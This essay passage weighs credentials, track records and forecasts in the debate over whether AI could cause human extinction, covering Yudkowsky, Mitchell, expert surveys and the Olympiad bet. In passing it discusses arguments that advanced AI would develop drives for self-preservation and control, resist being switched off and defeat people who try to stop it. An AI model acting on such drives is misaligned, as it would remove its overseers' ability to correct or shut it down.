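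Yudkowsky's two decades of work on alignment theory won't impress someone who thinks the field resembles astrology. The field's continuity with mainstream AI research counts against that comparison, because the standard AI textbook discusses his work and academic journals publish papers on the same problems. But that only shows that alignment is a legitimate subject. His forecast could still be wrong, just as an economist can be wrong about next year's recession.

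The farmers could also correct their beliefs by watching what happened to their sheep year after year, whereas Yudkowsky has spent his career thinking about a machine that nobody has built.

### An event that has never happened

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had very different views of experts. Kahneman had studied the errors people make in judgement, and Klein had studied how skilled professionals make decisions. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they found that they largely agreed on when experience makes a person's intuition reliable. Intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had a good chance to learn its regularities, which usually takes long practice with quick and clear feedback.

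Doctors and firefighters often work in conditions that let them learn which judgments are good, but people who predict the price of a single share, or political events many years ahead, don't. This learning is possible even when chance plays a large part. In poker, good moves reliably improve a player's prospects, so players can learn which moves are good.

Nobody has had feedback on their judgments about an AI that could wipe out humanity, and if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will get any in time to learn from it. So neither his feeling that doom is nearly certain nor a sceptic's feeling that the idea is silly comes from the kind of practice that makes a firefighter's hunch worth following. How sure they feel is also a poor guide to whether they are right.

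In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues that under uncertainty, experts' judgements are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts suffer from much the same biases. As a general rule, this is hard to reconcile with the skill that Kahneman and Klein recognise in firefighters, but it is more plausible for questions that nobody has had practice answering.

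There may still be experts on AI risk. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and people can also reason their way to a prediction. Even a new event can be predictable if it is made up of familiar parts. Goldman points out that when rocket scientists first tried to land a spacecraft on the moon, they had to choose the right series of steps from an indefinitely long list. They had no previous landing to learn from, but they had physics and engineering that people had tested on other things.

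Researchers and security specialists can be experts on the parts of the AI question they can test. Researchers find out quickly whether a training method produces the behaviour they wanted, and security specialists learn whether a defence holds against a clever attacker. But nobody has tested whether the same lessons would hold for a system far more capable than people, which is where Yudkowsky and his critics disagree most.

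A reporter who decides that nobody is an expert on extinction should apply that standard to a professor who says AI won't kill everyone as well as to Yudkowsky, who says it will.

### Which field's credential?

Using credentials to decide who is an expert requires a rule about which degrees count. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it takes evidence or skills from more than one field. His example is what killed the dinosaurs, which involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Working out whether AI will kill people, and what to do about it, takes an even more unusual mix of fields.

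| Part of the question | Whose training is relevant |
|---|---|
| Will anyone build a superintelligence, and when? | Machine learning researchers and forecasters |
| Would it pursue goals that nobody intended? | Machine learning and alignment researchers, and philosophers who study rational choice |
| Could it defeat people who tried to stop it? | Specialists in computer security, biology and defence |
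| Could governments enforce a worldwide ban? | Specialists in arms control and diplomacy |
| How much risk of war is worth accepting to prevent it? | No one profession |

Decisions about AI risk depend partly on values. *Expertise revisited II*, a later paper by Collins and Evans, separates the technical phase of such decisions from the political phase. Hinton may know better than a voter with no education in AI how much danger there is, but the voter has as much right to an opinion on how much danger is acceptable.

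Nobody in this debate is trained in everything on the list. A doctorate in machine learning is relevant to the first two questions but of little use on arms control. Yudkowsky and Soares go beyond their expertise when they describe how to enforce a treaty, as does a computer scientist who says the treaty could never work.

Critics of the warnings have the same problem. In May 2023, after Hinton spoke publicly about the dangers of AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that it was important to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They work on the ethics and regulation of technology, so they were within their field when they argued that AI is already doing harm. But Hinton knows much more than they do about neural networks. A rule that required expertise in machine learning would admit him and exclude them, while a rule that admitted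 professors from any relevant field would include all three, and the reporter would still have to decide between them.

Ballantyne recommends that trespassers learn the other field, become less confident, or work with people who have the missing expertise. Becoming less confident would change extreme estimates a lot. Yudkowsky told Kevin Roose that AI had a 99.5 per cent chance of killing him. That estimate requires at least that somebody will build a superintelligence, that it will have deadly goals, and that people will fail to stop it. For the combined chance to be 99.5 per cent, each of the three has to be about 99.8 per cent likely on average, given the ones before it. It is hard to see how anyone, with or without a doctorate, could justify that much confidence across three different fields. Yudkowsky could answer that each step can happen in many ways, so preventing one of them changes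 little.

A sceptic doesn't need to be nearly as sure of anything. If she gives each of the three steps a 20 per cent chance, the chance of all three is below 1 per cent. But she would also be judging fields outside her own, and if she raised each step to 50 per cent out of modesty, the chance of all three would be 12.5 per cent.

### Goldman's five sources applied to two people

Melanie Mitchell is a good person to compare with Yudkowsky because she is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute with a doctorate in computer science, and she doubts that AI will destroy humanity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) quotes her April 2024 interview with El País, in which she called the idea "very unlikely and speculative". She also said she didn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

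| Goldman's source | Yudkowsky | Mitchell | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | A book-length case in which reviewers found gaps | A brief reason in the interview, and longer work elsewhere on the limits of AI | Unclear |
| Agreement of other experts | Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also think the danger is serious | None of those three thinks that doom is nearly certain | Depends on the claim |
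| Appraisals and credentials | No degree, and mixed outside reviews of his institute's research | Doctorate and professorship | Mitchell |
| Interests and biases | His institute depends on donors who fear AI | No obvious financial stake | Mitchell, slightly |
| Track record | Some failed forecasts, and an early warning that others later took up | Needs the same scrutiny | Not settled |

A rule that judged expertise by credentials would use only the third row and choose Mitchell. That may be the right choice, but it ignores the other rows. Her remark about human values contradicts one of Yudkowsky's main premises, that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits. She states her view as a belief, without an argument, although an interview is a poor place for one. A reader can't decide who is right about that premise by comparing their degrees.

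The answer in the second row depends on whether the reporter asks if AI could destroy humanity or if it almost certainly will.

Interests can matter a great deal even among highly qualified people. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A reporter who checked only whether the researchers had doctorates would have missed this difference.

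Track records are harder to judge than Goldman's eclipse example suggests. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Yudkowsky's past judgements are a reason to defer to him less. The writer criticises his belief that AI would improve very suddenly, saying it was unreasonable to be very confident of this in the early or mid-2000s because the arguments for it had significant gaps. But after readers offered a kinder interpretation of another example, the writer said that example needed more caveats or should perhaps be removed. Anyone in Santa Fe can see whether an eclipse has happened, but deciding whether Yudkowsky was wrong about an abstract argument takes some of the expertise that a novice lacks.

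Goldman says he has no algorithm for settling such cases, and he doesn't say how much weight each source should get. A reporter can at least tell readers when the sources disagree. Here, a reporter could say in one sentence that Mitchell has a much stronger academic record than Yudkowsky, but that some scientists with records at least as strong as Mitchell's share his worry, though not his certainty.

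### Does dismissing a risk need stronger grounds than raising it?

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that talk of extinction, by presenting AI as an all-powerful machine, encourages countries to race to develop it, which helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. It also said such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

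Huw Price, an emeritus professor of philosophy at Cambridge, replied within weeks in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). He developed the argument on his own in a 2024 paper, *Big Bang, Low Bar*. Price is a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

His principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals for its booster rockets had warned that the seals could fail in cold weather, and the night before the launch they argued for hours against it. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, and the company's managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic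 failure, but engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted afterwards put the risk at about 1 in 100.

A precaution can be worth taking even if the threat is very unlikely. It is worth taking when the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm, is greater than its downsides. If those downsides are as bad as losing 1,000 lives, and the precaution would remove a threat to the lives of all eight billion people, it is worth taking as long as the threat is more likely than 1 in 8 million. Someone would have to be almost completely certain that the threat isn't real to reject it.

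Price concludes that the burden of proof is unequal, because someone who raises a grave risk has to show only that it isn't negligible, while someone who dismisses it has to show that it is. He thinks people should be sceptical even of real experts who are too dismissive. He argues that Nature's editors couldn't have had the expertise to be so sure, and calls their dismissiveness "little short of reckless".

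This argument helps Yudkowsky less than it may seem to. To show that the warnings don't come from fringe figures, Price cites Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures. He also tells people facing a new risk to listen to experts, as far as they can identify them. He allows that people can be good sources because of "training, experience or simple insight", but somebody still has to recognise them as good sources.

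Without some such filter, anybody could demand anything by describing a big enough catastrophe, however unlikely, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Price answers that the problem doesn't arise here because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He cites a survey that Rob Bensinger of MIRI conducted among people already working on AI risk. But their estimates can't settle the matter if the dispute is about whose estimates should count.

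The best answer to Price is that his principle applies to both sides. Besides asking for attention to smaller problems, the Nature editorial warned that a race to build AI weapons was increasing the risk of catastrophic conflict. If weak evidence is enough to take a large disaster seriously, then the possibility that talk of doomsday feeds such a race deserves attention too. So does the risk of nuclear war that Yudkowsky was willing to accept in the remedy he proposed in TIME. When both acting and not acting could lead to disaster, people still have to compare the probabilities, and the burden of proof no longer falls on one side.

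Nature offers thin evidence that doomsday talk is dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings of extinction had caused the boom in AI investment. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the worry. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but their point is reasonable. Price can't rely much on it, though, because by his own principle thin evidence isn't enough to dismiss a grave danger.

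His argument is strongest when the precaution costs little. Funding research into a possible catastrophe is inexpensive and doesn't prevent anyone from dealing with present harms, as Brauner and Chan (2023) also argued in TIME, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. His argument is much weaker as a defence of a worldwide ban backed by airstrikes. Reporting a warning from somebody without a degree takes a newspaper only a few paragraphs and some calls to people who disagree, but an editor considering whether to recommend the ban ought to consult people who know how wars start.

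## Whether credentials and track records predict who is right

Alvin Goldman's case for credentials assumes that their holders know more about the question than outsiders do, and that they or their teachers have been right before. Researchers have tested both assumptions for AI, but only in small surveys and on the few forecasts that can already be scored.

### What AI experts know about the argument

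For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people who work on AI, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10 per cent, or 111 people, took part. They rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", Yudkowsky and Soares's premise that staying switched on and gathering resources would help a system achieve almost any goal.

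Of these experts, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The main text says that 21 per cent knew the idea well or fairly well, so the other 16 per cent must have known it a little. The abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, so a reporter who quotes the abstract will make the experts look less informed than they were.

The experts who knew least about AI safety also worried least. Among those who knew a good deal about "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But the link between knowledge and worry is usually weak. For example, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated is −0.23, so knowledge of the concept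 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they haven't encountered the arguments. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The sample makes it hard to tell which is true. Most of its safety researchers came from a Cambridge AI safety fellowship that also funded the survey, and their average answers are consistent with a group of just seven people. They knew the vocabulary and were worried, so even a group that small could have produced part of a weak correlation. They also knew slightly less machine learning than the other participants, so neither group had mastered the whole subject.

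Experts can understand an idea without knowing the term for it. In Field's survey, 51 per cent of the experts agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most of them barely knew the phrase "instrumental convergence". Experts can also reject a theory without knowing all its vocabulary, as an astronomer can dismiss astrology without knowing what a trine is. But an expert who tells a reporter that AI will never resist being switched off ought to know the argument that it would, and Field's survey gives reporters good reason to ask whether the expert knows it.

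The survey could also support opposite headlines. Among participants, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field then tested whether reading a passage could change the experts' minds. Each participant read one of four, assigned at random. In one, Stuart Russell explained the fears about alignment. Another came from *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher with a bachelor's degree from Columbia. The third was an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading.

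Participants liked Russell's passage best, but no passage changed their opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per passage, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The study also can't show whether Russell's professorship helped him, because he and Aschenbrenner had written different texts.

### Polls and opinion pages

Reporters often cite polls to show what experts think, but the poll's questions may not have covered the claim in the headline. In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who are honoured for long and distinguished careers in the field.

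In a single-question poll, Etzioni asked 193 fellows when "we" would achieve superintelligence, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. The poll used Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 fellows who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent answered "never". Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and inferred that the fellows saw no threat.

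In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was surprised to be counted as unworried. The two wrote that the same answers could have supported the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, and that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore climate change.

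Dafoe and Russell preferred a poll of the 100 most cited AI researchers, which Bostrom had cited. More than half of the respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This was at least the right question, but only 29 of the 100 answered it, and "on balance bad" covers outcomes much milder than extinction.

In his response, Etzioni apologised only for his article's quotation from an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Bostrom had a doctorate and a chair at Oxford, so high academic standing evidently doesn't prevent personal attacks.

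*New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises a later piece in which Etzioni listed signs that AGI was getting close. The signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine, included AI doctors and fully self-driving cars. Such a list is more useful than a count of opinions because readers can check the signs without knowing anyone's qualifications. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so at least one of the signs seems to be appearing.

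Experts' newspaper articles are another possible guide to their views. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read 74 opinion articles about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. They classed an article's main argument as short-term risk if it concerned a concrete present problem, and as long-term risk if it concerned a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence. Academics wrote or co-wrote ten of the eleven articles about long-term risk.

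None of those academics was a computer scientist. Computer science was the most common discipline overall in the study, with 15 entries, 13 for short-term risk and 2 for no risk. The long-term warnings came mainly from mathematics, economics, philosophy and neuroscience, and one person wrote all four of the mathematical ones.

The opinion articles may not show what their writers believed about extinction, though a Swedish reader could reasonably have concluded from them that the people who understand AI best weren't worried about it. Opinion pages show what people choose to write about and what editors accept, and a computer scientist who studies biased algorithms will probably write about biased algorithms. The count by discipline also covers only academics, so it doesn't show what the authors from industry had studied. Moa Johansson, a Chalmers University computer scientist and one of the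 study's authors, had co-written two of the articles, which her colleagues classified. One of them had a title that translates roughly as "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems".

Unlike Yudkowsky, nearly all the Swedish authors who warned of long-term risk had academic posts. An editor who required a university affiliation would have printed them, but might have rejected them all if the requirement had been a computer science degree.

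### Yudkowsky's failed predictions

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined Yudkowsky's track record rather than his education. Yudkowsky had recently published an essay that treated extinction as almost certain, and Garfinkel thought it was frightening people partly because Yudkowsky had written it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time.

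Garfinkel considers two of Yudkowsky's predictions clear failures. The first was about nanotechnology, which he understood as building machines from individual atoms. In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010", and he thought its deliberate misuse was virtually certain and could destroy the planet. He wanted to build a superintelligence first to prevent this. The second prediction was about that plan. In 2001 his institute's best guess was that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

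A doctorate might not have prevented Yudkowsky's first mistake. In the same passage, he wrote that Eric Drexler, who has an MIT doctorate in molecular nanotechnology and did more than anyone to popularise the subject, gave a rough estimate of 2013. If Yudkowsky reported this correctly, the leading credentialed expert was off by nearly as much.

Yudkowsky was wrong about when nanotechnology would come, but his prediction that it would destroy the planet is untested because nobody has built the technology he described. His warning about AI also includes separate claims about timing and danger. If he gets the timing wrong again, that would be a reason to trust his dates less, but it wouldn't show that a superintelligence is safe.

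Garfinkel's other examples are open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economics professor Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to build an AI that could rewrite itself. He didn't expect it to need much computing power. Hanson thought computing power and data would matter more, and today's AI depends on huge amounts of both. But Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by writing down facts and rules by hand. Garfinkel calls Cyc a clear dead end.

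Garfinkel says that he cherry-picked the examples on his list, that a full survey of Yudkowsky's predictions would look better, and that there was about a 50 per cent chance he would want to correct something. He also thinks AI deserves extremely serious attention, and put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits. In a footnote, he writes that some people are too dismissive of Yudkowsky because they give too much weight to his lack of traditional credentials.

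Yudkowsky's defenders answered that it was unfair to hold a 20-year-old's opinions against a man in his forties. He has disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, and the forecast about his institute's AI included the words "only a guess". His defenders also compared the nanotechnology essay to something from high school. Garfinkel replied that few students conclude that a new technology is about to kill everyone and then spend years trying to prevent it. He also found the old prediction strikingly similar to the current one. The early failure counts against Yudkowsky, but less than a recent one would.

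Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a better objection. He wrote that most people in the field have no bad predictions to find because they never made any big claims, and that for someone breaking new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but advised correcting for that and still giving his ideas a lot of weight, since Yudkowsky had noticed an important problem long before others did.

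Garfinkel answered that thinking originally and giving reliable probabilities are different abilities. Another commenter showed why the probabilities matter. Suppose a charity is deciding whether to spend money on preventing an engineered pandemic that could end humanity. If AI has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone anyway, the money does half as much good as it would if AI posed no such risk. If the chance is 99.99 per cent, the money does one ten-thousandth as much good. A charity that accepts Yudkowsky's ideas but not his confidence will spend its money very differently from one that accepts both.

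### A forecast with a result

Yudkowsky has also won a forecasting contest against someone with much better credentials. Paul Christiano, one of the advisers in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley and competed in the 2008 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. In November 2021 he and Yudkowsky were arguing about how AI would develop and looked for a disagreement that events would soon settle. They found that they disagreed about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025.

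Christiano set out the terms a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would reach the gold standard, under the time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky had said at least 16. Yudkowsky didn't offer a higher number, so Christiano treated his forecast as exactly 16 per cent.

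The programmer Simon Willison reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that in July 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI both scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Math Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), he writes that OpenAI tested its model under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet.

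The terms were open to some dispute. Both men had started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public competition that required developers to release their AI as open source before the Olympiad began. Neither company had done that. But Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that his figure was for the capability, with or without a release. On *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market that uses play money, Christiano had written that he hoped to resolve the question based on whether an AI built before the contest could get gold. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

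Yudkowsky had put the probability of an AI winning gold at twice Christiano's figure, so a reader who trusted the two equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Christiano calls this one "bit" of credit. If no AI had won gold, the reader should have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1.

Even 2 to 1 is probably too high. Neither man had studied the question for long, and Christiano pointed out that he had never worked on AI for proving theorems. One commenter would have put the ratio at only about 1.05 to 1. Christiano also did well on a harder forecast. He had given a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the Olympiad's hardest problem, and in 2025 both companies' systems failed on problem 6, which was designed to be the hardest.

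A longer series of bets would be much better evidence. Suppose Yudkowsky gave each event a 16 per cent chance, Christiano gave it 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky's figure was exactly right. A reader would still need, on average, nearly 90 independent bets before favouring Yudkowsky by 20 to 1.

In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent results in earlier forecasting contests, forecast the same event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives their probabilities for an Olympiad gold by 2025. The table compares them using the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

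| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Play-money market, early 2022 | 40–58% | 0.18–0.36 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2.3% | 0.95 |

Yudkowsky did better than the experts and much better than the superforecasters, but he still thought gold was unlikely, and people betting play money on a website beat all of them. One event isn't enough to rank forecasters, because someone who gives every new technology a 90 per cent chance would top this table with a score of 0.01 but do very badly over a hundred questions.

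### Whether professional standing predicts accuracy

Studies outside AI draw on many more forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent 20 years collecting more than 82,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts. In his 2005 book on them, he argued that the experts' predictions were no more reliable than those of non-experts (Annenberg School for Communication, *Philip Tetlock*).

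The experts in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* typically had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience. According to the economist Jason Collins, they barely beat a rule that gave each of three possible outcomes a 33 per cent chance, but they did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. More years of experience didn't help, and neither did forecasting in their own specialism. Tetlock found that their style of thinking mattered more, and that people who drew on many ideas did better than people who explained everything with one big idea. Yudkowsky's critics would put him in the second group, which also includes many professors.

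In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures, but not at forecasting. Ngo and Garfinkel could both accept the same description of Yudkowsky.

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked economists, other academic experts and non-experts to forecast how hard people would work at a task in 15 variations of an experiment. An expert's academic rank, field and number of citations did not correlate with accuracy. Experts as a group predicted the results more accurately than non-experts, but were no better at putting the 15 variations in order of effort. The average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual ones, so a reporter would have done better to average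 several junior researchers' forecasts than to quote one famous professor.

The traits that do predict accuracy are harder to fit into a short description of someone. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. The best forecasters tended to score well on tests of reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness. They also spent more time on each question and revised their forecasts more often. Yudkowsky considers it harmful to name particular years and usually declines to. This puts him at a disadvantage in revising his forecasts, because without a date he can't learn from events that he was too early.

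These studies mostly compare experts with other experts, so they don't show that knowledge is useless. In the 2022 tournament, educated members of the public did far worse than the typical participant, scoring at about the third percentile. Experts answering questions in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, and neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that continued the current trend. On four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters only 9.7 per cent. Knowing about AI apparently helped there, though both groups expected slower progress.

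A doctorate is one way to get that knowledge, but several people who built today's AI got it elsewhere. Alec Radford, the lead author of the papers on OpenAI's first two GPT models, had a bachelor's degree from a small engineering college. Noam Shazeer, who also has no doctorate, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of interpretability, has no degree.

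Their careers show that a rule requiring doctorates would exclude some of the people who know most about how these systems work. They are weaker support for Yudkowsky, because Radford and Shazeer could test their ideas by running a model, and so could everyone else. Three famous successes also don't show how often people without doctorates succeed, since most of those who failed are unknown.

### Forecasts in 2026

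The sharpest disagreement between credentialed panels and independent groups is now about dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a large panel about AI. Its *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts in August and September 2025, including 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics that each carried a prize of $1 million. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040.

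About 14 months later, in November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, the problem that the 2025 book gives to its fictional AI, Sable. The experts weren't wrong, since they had put the chance of such a result by 2040 at 60 per cent. But spread evenly over those years, that comes to about 4 points a year, so few of them can have expected it so soon.

The panel's other forecasts were cautious too. Murphy and colleagues write that the vast majority fell far short of AI company heads' statements about imminent superintelligence. In spring 2026, the panel forecast when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

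The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who left his doctorate unfinished, expects AI to advance much faster. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The group had moved its forecasts slightly earlier again by the middle of the year, and it moved them much earlier in November. Everyone who wrote the November update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows its development.

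| Who forecast it, and when | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, August–September 2025 | 60% chance that AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | Happened in November 2026 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated coder by mid-2028 (median) | Unresolved, but the project has since shortened its forecasts |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050 (median) | Unresolved |
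| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers, probably in 2027 | Unresolved |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35–65% chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | Unresolved |

The milestones aren't identical, since an AI could replace the best AI researchers and still be a poor lawyer. AI could therefore reach the first milestone in 2027 and the panel's much later. But the last forecast in the table is for a milestone close to the panel's, and the two groups' expectations differ by about twenty years.

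The results so far favour people who expected fast progress. Experts underestimated AI on the tournament's benchmarks and at the Olympiad, and the Riemann hypothesis was settled earlier than expected. But several of those results are in mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer, and AI may improve more slowly in jobs where success is harder to measure. The AI Futures Project has also changed its dates a good deal, as good forecasters do when they get new evidence, so a reporter who quotes one of its forecasts should say when it was made.

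If the project is wrong about 2027, readers will know in a little over a year, while the panel's median date is more than two decades away. Neither result would settle the argument about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was.
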